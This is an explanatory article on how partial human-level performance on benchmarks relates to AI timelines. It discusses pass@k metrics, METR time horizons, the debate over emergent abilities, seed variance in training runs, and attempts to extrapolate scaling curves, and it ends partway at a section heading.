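# Human-level performance on some tasks and what it implies for AI timelines

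## What does "human-level on a share of tasks" mean?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. It can write an essay, answer a question or produce working code by making that prediction over and over. Since about 2020, the best models have matched people on some tasks while failing at others, including some that people find easy. Some forecasters think this partial success suggests that AI able to do most human work is a few years away. Others think the failures show how much the models still lack, or doubt that anyone can tell from test scores how far away such AI is.

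When someone says that a model is "human-level on 20% of tasks", it is unclear which humans they mean and whether the model would succeed on the same 20% if it tried again.

### The basic terms

A model's performance depends a good deal on the wording of its prompt, the text that a user gives it to work from. The writer Gwern, who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020, reported that adding commas to long numbers greatly improved its arithmetic, and that a better prompt raised its score on one test of word meanings from below chance to above 70%.

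A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Humanity's Last Exam consists of hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out, and the newsletter Understanding AI later reported a score of 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1. The newsletter also points out that there is no obvious way to compare scores across benchmarks. The same score would mean less on an easier exam, so the share of tasks a model can do depends on which tasks are in the benchmark.

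Developers train a model by running it on a huge body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, to improve its predictions. Training computation is the amount of arithmetic this takes. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives its training computation as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as model size, data or computation grows. A simple version is L = (C₀/C)^a, where L is the loss, C is the training computation, and researchers choose C₀ and a to fit the models they already have. If a were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the loss by about 11%. GPT-3's loss roughly matched the prediction from the trend in much smaller models. The practical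 effect of a lower loss is harder to predict. Gwern, for example, found it hard to say what a drop of 0.1 bits per character would mean for writing fiction.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A timeline is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will arrive, and a careful one spreads probability over many years. For example, *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. His threshold is itself a share of tasks, but those tasks span the whole economy, and no benchmark comes close to covering them.

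### GPT-3 and the forecasts of 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It was 116 times the size of GPT-2, released the year before, and users could get it to attempt a new task by describing the task in the prompt or showing a few examples. The results were very uneven. Gwern got good satire and poetry from it, but it was poor at the kind of common sense that people find effortless after childhood. Gwern had read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, but with GPT-3 and a well-tuned prompt, about one in five was good enough, perhaps one in three.

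Some readers shortened their timelines immediately. One forum commenter went from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Another commenter in the discussion described a surge of alarm, then calmed down by reasoning that GPT-3 was roughly what they should have expected after GPT-2, so any change now only meant that they had misjudged GPT-2 a year earlier.

Irpan changed his forecast less. In 2015 he gave AGI a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. He later moved those dates to 2035 and 2045, and left his 90% date at 2070. GPT-3 prompted him to write about the change, but he had made it before people began playing with the model. His reasons included better research tools, faster progress in learning from unlabelled data and a larger role for computation than he had assumed. He admitted that he chose the exact years by gut feeling.

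The evidence that moves forecasters has changed along with the models. The commenters of 2020 had text samples and a few benchmark scores. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards shorter timelines after reading it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Both were arguing from the pace of work at a company.

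### Three things that 20% can mean

Take the claim that a model is human-level on 20% of tasks. The speaker might mean any of these:

- The model is always right on a fifth of the tasks and always wrong on the others. The 20% is then a share of tasks, meaning the fraction of a stated set on which the model matches a stated human standard.
- The model is right a fifth of the time on every task. The 20% is then a per-task success rate, which is how often a model succeeds when it attempts the same task many times.
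- A fifth of what the model writes could pass for a person's work. The 20% then describes a pile of samples, and it depends on who is judging them.

An ordinary benchmark run, with one attempt at each task, cannot distinguish the share of tasks a model can do from its success rate on each task. Suppose model A always solves the same 20% of tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of solving each task. Both score about 20%, though B's score varies by chance.

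Repeated attempts at each task distinguish model A from model B, and researchers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model's success rate on a task is p and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Model B has a p of 0.2 on each task, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and its pass^5 is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. For model A, p is always either 1 or 0, so both measures equal its single-attempt success rate for any k.

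| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on one attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Pass@5 | 20% | 67% |
| Pass^5 | 20% | 0.03% |

Whether A or B is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the answers. If a computer can test each attempt, five tries per task with B yield a right answer on two tasks out of three, while A stays at one in five however often it runs. Without a check, B's user can't tell which answers are right, and four-fifths of them are wrong. A is then more useful, provided its user knows which fifth of the tasks it can do.

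The two models also differ in how much they still have to improve. A lacks most of the abilities on the list, while B has all of them in some form but is inconsistent. A forecaster who thinks further training easily makes a model consistent should therefore find B much more impressive.

### Where real models fall

Real models are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks for an agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer) running on OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

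Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on each of the tasks where its results varied. Its score on one attempt would then be 50%, its pass@5 about 66% and its pass^5 about 34%. A type A model with the same score would get 50% on both pass@5 and pass^5, and a type B model would get 97% and 3%. So GPT-5 was closer to type A, and another try would not have fixed most of its failures on these tasks.

A model that succeeds "every time" on a task in METR's tests may still fail at it more often than many employers would accept. METR runs each task six times, and a model with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in all six runs more than half the time. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025. Newer models can complete longer tasks, so the tasks on which their results vary are presumably harder.

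Counting samples that pass for human is a different measure, and the result can vary widely with the judge. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) asked people without special expertise to tell GPT-3's writing from human writing in stories, news articles and recipes. Each genre had 50 human pieces and 50 from GPT-3, which was given three human examples in its prompt. Without training, the readers did no better than chance, so by their standard practically all of GPT-3's output in these genres was human-level. Gwern, who was choosing poems worth showing off, would have said one in five for the same model. Neither count measures whether GPT-3 could do any particular task, since a recipe can read well and still produce an inedible cake.

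### Which human, and doing what?

Whether a model is "human-level" also depends on which humans it is compared with. An average adult would have no idea how to answer most of Humanity's Last Exam, so a model that gets 44.7% of it right is far above that level. A specialist might still beat the model in her own subject, so a headline could accurately describe the same score as above or below human level.

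METR is unusually explicit about who its human participants are. They are skilled professionals in the relevant fields, most of them from universities in the world's top 100, with an average of about five years' experience. They mostly get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. But they start each task with no prior knowledge of the project, as a new hire or freelance contractor would, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. METR therefore thinks its human times probably overestimate how long an expert needs.

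The result also depends on the time limit. METR asks its professionals to finish as fast as they can, and agents are typically several times faster than the people on the tasks the agents complete successfully. A short time limit therefore favors the model, which loses that advantage when there is no deadline and only the quality of the finished work counts.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's data to test how much the choice of human affects a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, here 50%. METR bases most of its human times on successful attempts only. Including people who tried and failed makes the tasks look harder and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the ordinary variation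 between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes could be one hour or more than five. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Errors in the human baseline therefore weaken the claim that a model has reached human level today much more than they weaken estimates of how quickly models are improving.

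The largest gap is between matching human test scores and doing the job. A benchmark task generally comes with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, while most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and results that no program can grade. METR calls its own tasks "cleaner" than real work for this reason, and it found that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

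The gap has persisted despite a great deal of progress. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and rated it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Later in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer measurements, which include open-ended work such as designing an evaluation that METR's own researchers would want to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on real assignments from employees than on METR's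 original, more checkable tasks.

The set of tasks that models can do at human level is also changing. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and Newsroom America reports that newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar".

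## Do abilities jump to human level as models grow?

The share of tasks that models can do has risen as developers have built larger models, and it could keep rising in two ways. Models might improve gradually at every task, so that repeated tests would show their performance approaching human level. Or they might fail completely at a task until a larger model can suddenly do it. In that case, a model's failures would be a poor guide to what larger models can do, and the successor to a model that matches people on 20% of tasks might match them on 60%.

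### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, made the best-known case that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of score against training computation, the line stays flat near chance and then rises sharply.

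"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes its examples mostly from results that other researchers had already published. One is an arithmetic test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models also started close to zero and rose sharply at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

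Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including mathematics, history and law. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

Sceptics of scaling have the most trouble explaining results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-3 could not beat chance on it with one example in the prompt, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM later beat chance with essentially the same design, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training computation.

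An ability doesn't always appear at the same model size, though. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model, both more than twice its size, scored near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

### Above chance, but not human

The threshold that models cross in these graphs is the accuracy of random guessing. The definition of emergence doesn't refer to human performance, which can be much higher. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. An accuracy of 8% is far better than random guessing, but even 80% is poor for an adult with pencil and paper.

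The other jumps were also modest. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods, DeepMind's Gopher rose to a little more than 20% above chance at its largest size. Wei and colleagues warn that an ability could emerge and then plateau, and that more scale may never bring it to the desired level. They also list dozens of tasks on which no model had yet beaten guessing. Even if all their examples hold up, they show a forecaster when models start to do better than chance at a task, which may be long before the models match people.

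The jumps may also look sudden because of the wide gaps between model sizes. The GPT-3 models on these graphs go from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion, and the Gopher models go from 7 billion to 280 billion. Performance could improve steadily between those sizes and the graph would still show a jump.

### How a score can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation of the same graphs. If models improve steadily but the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score will stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the models did not change suddenly.

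If a problem has ten steps that must all be right, and a model has the same chance of success on each step regardless of how it did on the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Success on each step | Average steps right, out of 10 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

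Going from 0.50 to 0.80, the model learns to get three more steps right and its score rises by only 11 points. Going from 0.80 to 0.99, it gains fewer than two steps and the score rises by about 80 points. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. With 200 questions, the model in the top row would most likely get none right, and would look the same as a model that couldn't do a single step. (An agent working through a long task faces the same multiplication.)

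Schaeffer and colleagues apply a scaling law to the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word), L = (c/N)^a, using the number of parameters N in place of training computation. The chance of getting one token right is p = e^(−L), and the chance of getting all k tokens of an answer right is p^k. If answers are scored by the number of wrong tokens instead, the expected count is about k(1 − p), which falls gradually as the model grows. They admit that errors on different tokens aren't really independent, as p^k assumes. If one mistake in carrying tends to make several digits wrong together, the model will produce more perfect answers than p^k predicts for the same error rate.

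The GPT-3 addition figures fit this explanation fairly well. If an answer has four digits and the model gets each one right independently, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95%. Whole-answer accuracy rose ten times as much between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters as between 6 billion and 13 billion, but per-digit accuracy rose only about twice as much. Since the second interval covers a far larger increase in size, per-digit accuracy improved less per tenfold increase in parameters than it had over the first.

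Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by running four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for exact answers, the jump appeared on the longer ones. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

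They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors and the source of many of the claimed cases. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under one of two metrics, based on whether the model gave the highest probability to the right option or whether its output matched the right answer exactly. These are natural ways to score multiple-choice questions and short answers, so plenty of smoothly improving tasks presumably use them too, which makes the 92% figure weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps than it looks. Stronger evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the right one.

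They also made an ability seem to emerge suddenly in image models, where nobody had reported such a jump. As small networks for reconstructing photographs grew, their average error fell smoothly. But counting only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff produced a sharp jump.

Wei and colleagues had already checked six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the right answers fell even while the score stayed at chance. But on the three tasks where models had to write out an answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply, so the progress may not have been entirely steady. They also tried metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also change sharply, and they show in simulations that a small increase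 in the error rate makes both fall steeply.

The 2023 paper concludes that some claimed emergent abilities are artefacts of measurement and that others may be real. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, where he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." That follows only if someone is already tracking a measure that improves smoothly and knows what value the task requires. Addition has such a measure, but it is much less clear what the measure would be for running a company or finding a new drug.

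### When only a complete answer is useful

Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that if the question is 100 plus 278, 376 is a much more accurate answer than −9.34. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei used a similar sum to question partial credit. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, so giving partial credit for 37 seems unhelpful. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but argues that people ultimately want an exact match on many tasks.

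Koyejo's metric is better for measuring whether the model is improving, and Wei's is better for deciding whether to use it. A program that doesn't run is useless to its buyer, however few characters are wrong, so for her the jump from 11% to 90% in the table is real.

A commenter in a 2021 forum discussion extended this from the steps of one answer to whole abilities. He argued that many tasks people care about need several abilities at once, and that a model well below human level in any one of them will score near zero. The share of tasks on which AI roughly matches people might therefore rise by only a few percent over decades, while the underlying abilities approach human level, and then rise very quickly.

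Suppose a task needs four abilities, and a model applies three of them correctly 95% of the time and the fourth 10% of the time. It succeeds on about 9% of attempts. Raising the three strong abilities to 99% increases the success rate only to about 10%, while leaving them at 95% and raising the weak one to 90% increases it to about 77%. Anyone watching only the final score would miss the progress on the strong abilities and be surprised by the jump when the weak one improved.

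The commenter offered this as a guess about general intelligence and gave no measurements. Another participant pointed out that the commenter's scale of ability looked like the logarithm of model size, so each further step would need several times more resources. That would slow the approach to the threshold but not remove it.

### Many small jumps can make a smooth curve

In 2021, Gwern argued against forecasts that rely on the loss alone and proposed an explanation for how loss can fall smoothly while abilities jump. In this explanation, a model learns hundreds or thousands of separate things, each with its own plateau and breakthrough. The loss averages over all of them, which smooths out the jumps. Scores on individual tasks average over far fewer things, so the jumps remain visible.

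Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this idea in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, using models with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. Across more than 110 training runs, they tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own fixed context. For most tokens, the loss stayed high, dropped quickly and then stayed low. The drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in timing, with many early in training and fewer and fewer later.

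Wang and colleagues combined one typical drop in a token's loss with the measured spread of drop timings, and closely reproduced the rate at which total loss fell as they varied training length, amount of data or model size. They then gave a model more of the text containing tokens whose loss was about to drop, and its loss fell 11% faster. This suggests that the timings reflect something about how the model learns, rather than just being a convenient way to describe the curve.

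Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) reached a similar view by another method in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They grouped training examples whose loss changed together and found breakthroughs in arithmetic and English that were not visible in the overall loss.

So Gwern seems to have been right about tokens. Extending that conclusion to abilities takes a further inference, because learning to predict one word in one sentence is much less than learning to add. The experiments are also small by current standards, with the largest model less than one-twentieth the size of GPT-3.

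### Training the same model hundreds of times

All of these graphs show one score for each model size, but models of the same size can score differently by chance. Training begins from random parameters and shows the model its text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Because training is expensive, researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they can't tell how much of its score was luck.

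Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used models small enough to train hundreds of times. In their counting task, the model gets two numbers and must write out every number from the first to the second. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds at each model size. In their addition task, they trained on problems up to length 35 and tested on problems up to length 40, using 200 seeds at each model size. To make addition learnable, they let the model write its answer backwards and gave it hints about which digits line up.

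At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some runs learned a method that worked on longer problems, others failed, and relatively few ended up in between. With the same data and training settings, changing the seed was enough to change the apparent trend. As the counting models grew, performance jumped suddenly with one seed and improved in nearly a straight line with another.

As the addition models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. But the fraction of runs that scored above 20% rose much more steadily, and so did the average score of those runs.

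Suppose, for example, that a run has a 20% chance of success at the smallest of four model sizes, and a 40%, 60% and 80% chance at the next three. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which could easily mislead it into concluding that it had found the size at which the ability appears. It also has a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail where a smaller one succeeded.

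Zhao and colleagues did find one threshold that the odds of a run succeeding can't explain. No addition model succeeded at the smallest sizes, but some very successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers in one set of experiments and at a width of two attention heads in another. They interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task needs. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have overestimated it.

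The addition runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no cutoff. Exact scoring was therefore not the only cause of the clusters. Schaeffer's explanation cannot account for this result, because it predicts smooth improvement on a continuous measure, and a gap remained between the runs that had learned the method and the runs that had not.

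They found the same pattern in grammar. Small models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions, which requires knowing which verb to move to the front. Models with three layers scored around 70% and applied no rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but a few consistently applied the wrong rule and scored 0%.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues ran a more realistic test on two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 different resets. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters,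 one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored about as well as guessing or better. The larger model did so consistently with only 10%.

On the 0.5-billion-parameter model with the 10% mixture, the split also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on general text had one smooth peak across the same 80 seeds. So runs with similar loss on general text, the measure used in scaling laws, can differ sharply in what they can do.

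However, "success" here mostly meant relearning to reply in the multiple-choice format, which was the main difference between the clusters. Guessing gives a score of 25% on MMLU, and the models in the lower cluster scored below that because they didn't give a valid answer. The better runs also recovered some knowledge, but the extra training was too limited to restore the original models' scores. This is a small real example of the several-abilities argument, in which the ability holding the models back was a trivial one. It is weak evidence about whether a frontier model would jump from ignorance to expertise.

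The method also has limits. Resetting two parts of a finished model leaves most of its learning in place, so the resulting variation may differ from the variation between models trained from scratch. The counting and addition models were trained from scratch, but each took only hours to train on a single graphics processor. Luck may also matter less in larger models, since in most of these experiments more runs succeeded as the models grew. In the counting experiment, though, widening the models lowered the average score for a while because fewer runs succeeded, even though the scores of successful runs kept rising.

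### Jumps within a single training run

A model can also acquire an ability suddenly during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies at many points in training. The study used ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and tracked the probability that a model gave to the right next token. This measure is graded, so a cutoff in the scoring can't produce a jump.

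On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a point that varied by seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Each task was a single prompt, so these are very narrow abilities.

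Baherwani and colleagues also found that the jump came when some of the models' attention heads, which select the earlier words that a model draws on, went from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the relevant words. When the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump and put them into the copy saved just before it, the earlier copy performed the task almost as well as the later one. Krakauer and colleagues think the word "emergence" should be reserved for cases with evidence of new internal structure like this, and they point out that emergence in physics doesn't have to be sudden.

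A sudden change can still be predictable. Induction heads are parts of a model that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when they form, based on how much text the model processes at each training step and how long each passage is. The timing barely varied across three random seeds. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that five Pythia models all became good at copying at about 2.1 billion tokens of training. At the previous saved checkpoint they could barely copy, but a simpler component that copying depends on had already reached about ten times its starting strength.

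These results seem to conflict with the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found. The difference may arise because copying patterns helps with almost any text, so every run learns it as early as possible, while the timing of rarer skills depends more on chance. Wang and colleagues also found that the loss on individual tokens dropped at similar times across seeds.

The evidence on broader tasks is mixed. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) looked at BIG-Bench tasks on which performance jumps between finished models of different sizes, and found that it grew smoothly during training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a tipping point on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, where scores began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. The tipping point remained under two graded scores,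 the Brier score and the probability of the right answer. Models may partly have been learning the multiple-choice format at that point, as in the Qwen experiment, but the result shows that graded scoring can't be relied on to smooth every curve.

### Which jumps are left?

The jump in an exact score is real, but by itself it is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model, because the multiplication in the table is enough to produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in the models' internals. Researchers still don't know which changes in behavior reflect a real change of mechanism. Forecasters can address this in practice by recording partial progress wherever a task allows it, but even then many tasks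 don't improve smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

The evidence is strongest for jumps within a training run, because they appear in graded measures and researchers can link some of them to changes inside the model. But this evidence comes from small models and mostly from narrow skills. In Zhao's grammar experiment, a single run could reach perfect performance. No comparable result exists for a broad human skill in a large model.

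Jumps in usefulness are also real, but they come at different times for different users. On the ten-step problem, a user who can check answers and accepts 50% success needs the model to get each step right 93.3% of the time. A user who needs 99% success needs 99.9% on each step, an error rate about 67 times lower. Steady improvement therefore reaches the first user's threshold long before the second's, and the effect on the economy would be more gradual than what either user experiences.

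The share of tasks solved is an average over many abilities, much as the loss is an average over many tokens. If a hundred abilities each arrive suddenly but at different times, the share still rises gradually. For it to leap from 20% to 60%, a large fraction of the remaining tasks would have to depend on the same missing ability. Models that hadn't learned the multiple-choice format scored poorly in all 57 MMLU subjects, but learning it raised their scores only to the level of guessing. A forecaster who expects a leap to human level needs to identify a missing ability that most of the unsolved tasks require, in a model that can already do nearly everything else those tasks require.

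## How well do scaling trends predict which tasks come next?

A forecaster can plot the scores of past models and extend the curve without knowing which abilities a model lacks. This works fairly well for averages over many tasks but much worse for single tasks, especially those on which every model so far has scored near zero.

### From computation to loss, and from loss to score

Forecasters usually start by fitting a scaling law to existing models to estimate the loss that a larger training run would reach. They then plot the existing models' benchmark scores against their losses, draw a curve through the points, and find the score at the estimated loss.

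Benchmark scores normally follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, because they can't stay below chance or rise above 100%. A straight line must therefore fail eventually. The questions also vary in difficulty. If a few are easy, most are middling and a few are very hard, the score will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

The standard S-curve is score = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x increases as the loss falls. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.5 to x, a score that starts at 5% would rise to 19%, 51%, 83% and 96%. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 33% for the third. But S-curves are also hard to extrapolate from a few low, noisy scores, because many different curves pass close to them and differ in where the steep part begins.

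The method can be very accurate when there is plenty of data. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits separate curves for 17 tasks and averages the results to predict a combined score called CORE. It predicted a score of 0.3837 for a model left out of the fitting, and the model scored 0.3865.

### Extending GPT-3's curves

In 2020 the researcher Lukas Finnveden looked for scaling trends in GPT-3's benchmark scores. OpenAI had trained eight sizes of the model and published their scores on many benchmarks. Finnveden sorted these into 11 categories, such as translation, trivia and reading comprehension. He rescaled each score so that 0% matched random guessing and 100% matched his estimate of the best possible result. Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates as the models' loss fell.

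Two of the three exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling the letters of words, where performance jumped sharply at the largest model sizes. Finnveden thought these tasks were narrow, so a model that learned the trick could apply it nearly every time. A commenter attributed the jumps to the way GPT-3 receives text, in chunks of several characters that hide individual letters and digits. He predicted that models given single characters would improve more smoothly and could match GPT-3 at a much smaller size.

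The third exception was adversarial inference, in which a model judges whether a statement is consistent with a short passage. People had written the questions in three rounds, trying to fool a newly trained language model in each. Only the full-sized GPT-3 had begun to make progress on them.

Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores across the categories would require at least a thousandfold increase in computation, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough. He expected a model that good to automate tasks such as routine customer service, though probably not most of the economy.

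Finnveden (2022), *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, compared the extrapolated curves with results from Google's PaLM. PaLM's average performance was almost exactly on trend. It beat the trend on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and made large gains on adversarial inference. It was on trend for common sense and reading, and below trend for trivia, filling in missing words and working out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden didn't read much into the average because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily. He also noted that PaLM had benefited from two years of better methods, so being merely on trend for its size was arguably a bit disappointing.

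By then the scaling law that the forecast relied on had changed. DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that developers had been training models on too little text for their size, so reaching a given loss took less computation than Finnveden had assumed. That moved his benchmark forecast earlier. It had the opposite effect on a forecast that assumed AI would need about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, because a model of that size would now need far more training text. Finnveden estimated that this raised that forecast's median computation by a factor of about 300.

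His 2023 update added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. PaLM 2 was near the trend, but he had to rely on a leaked figure for its size, and the top of his plausible range for its training computation was more than three times the bottom. GPT-4's developers had published scores on only four of his benchmarks. Its average on those four was also on trend. It did better than predicted on grade-school science, worse on pronouns and on reading with arithmetic, and as predicted on everyday events.

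The average trend therefore held for three new models, although the last two were weak tests. The curves were less useful for choosing between categories, because some were too high and others too low.

### Do past gains on a task predict the next gain?

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, argued that progress on single tasks is close to unpredictable. She compared how much DeepMind's Gopher models improved on each task between a small model and the 7-billion-parameter one, and then between that model and the 280-billion-parameter one. If some tasks are easy for larger models to learn and others are hard, the tasks that improved quickly on the first step should also improve quickly on the second, but the correlation was about zero. She got much the same result on MMLU, on the step from Gopher to Chinchilla, and on PaLM, where the first gain explained about 4%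 of the variation in the second.

Several readers replied that the scores were too noisy. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, and a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Vance answered that noise should make the correlation negative. Both gains are calculated from the middle model's score, so if that score is too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks too big and the second too small.

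A simple version of her argument assumes that each task truly improves by the same amount on both steps. If those true gains vary between tasks with variance s², and each score has an independent error with variance e², the correlation between the two measured gains is

(s² − e²) / (s² + 2e²).

With no noise this is 1, and with only noise it is −0.5. It is zero only when s² and e² are equal. That could easily happen once, but it would be an odd coincidence in every family of models she tried.

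Others objected that percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%. Vance repeated the Gopher analysis with the scores transformed to stretch out both ends, and the correlation was still zero. Another objection was that dozens of tasks tested on one pair of models amount to a single observation about the effect of model size.

A commenter gave the most convincing explanation, which keeps the S-curves but drops the assumption of equal gains. Suppose performance on a task stays flat, rises over less than a hundredfold increase in model size, and then levels off. Vance's two larger Gopher models differ in size by a factor of about 40, so most of the rise could happen between them. The gain on one step would then poorly predict the gain on the next, even without any randomness in the tasks. A developer with many models of intermediate size could see the rise begin, which an outsider couldn't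 do from three published scores.

### Testing the curves on more models

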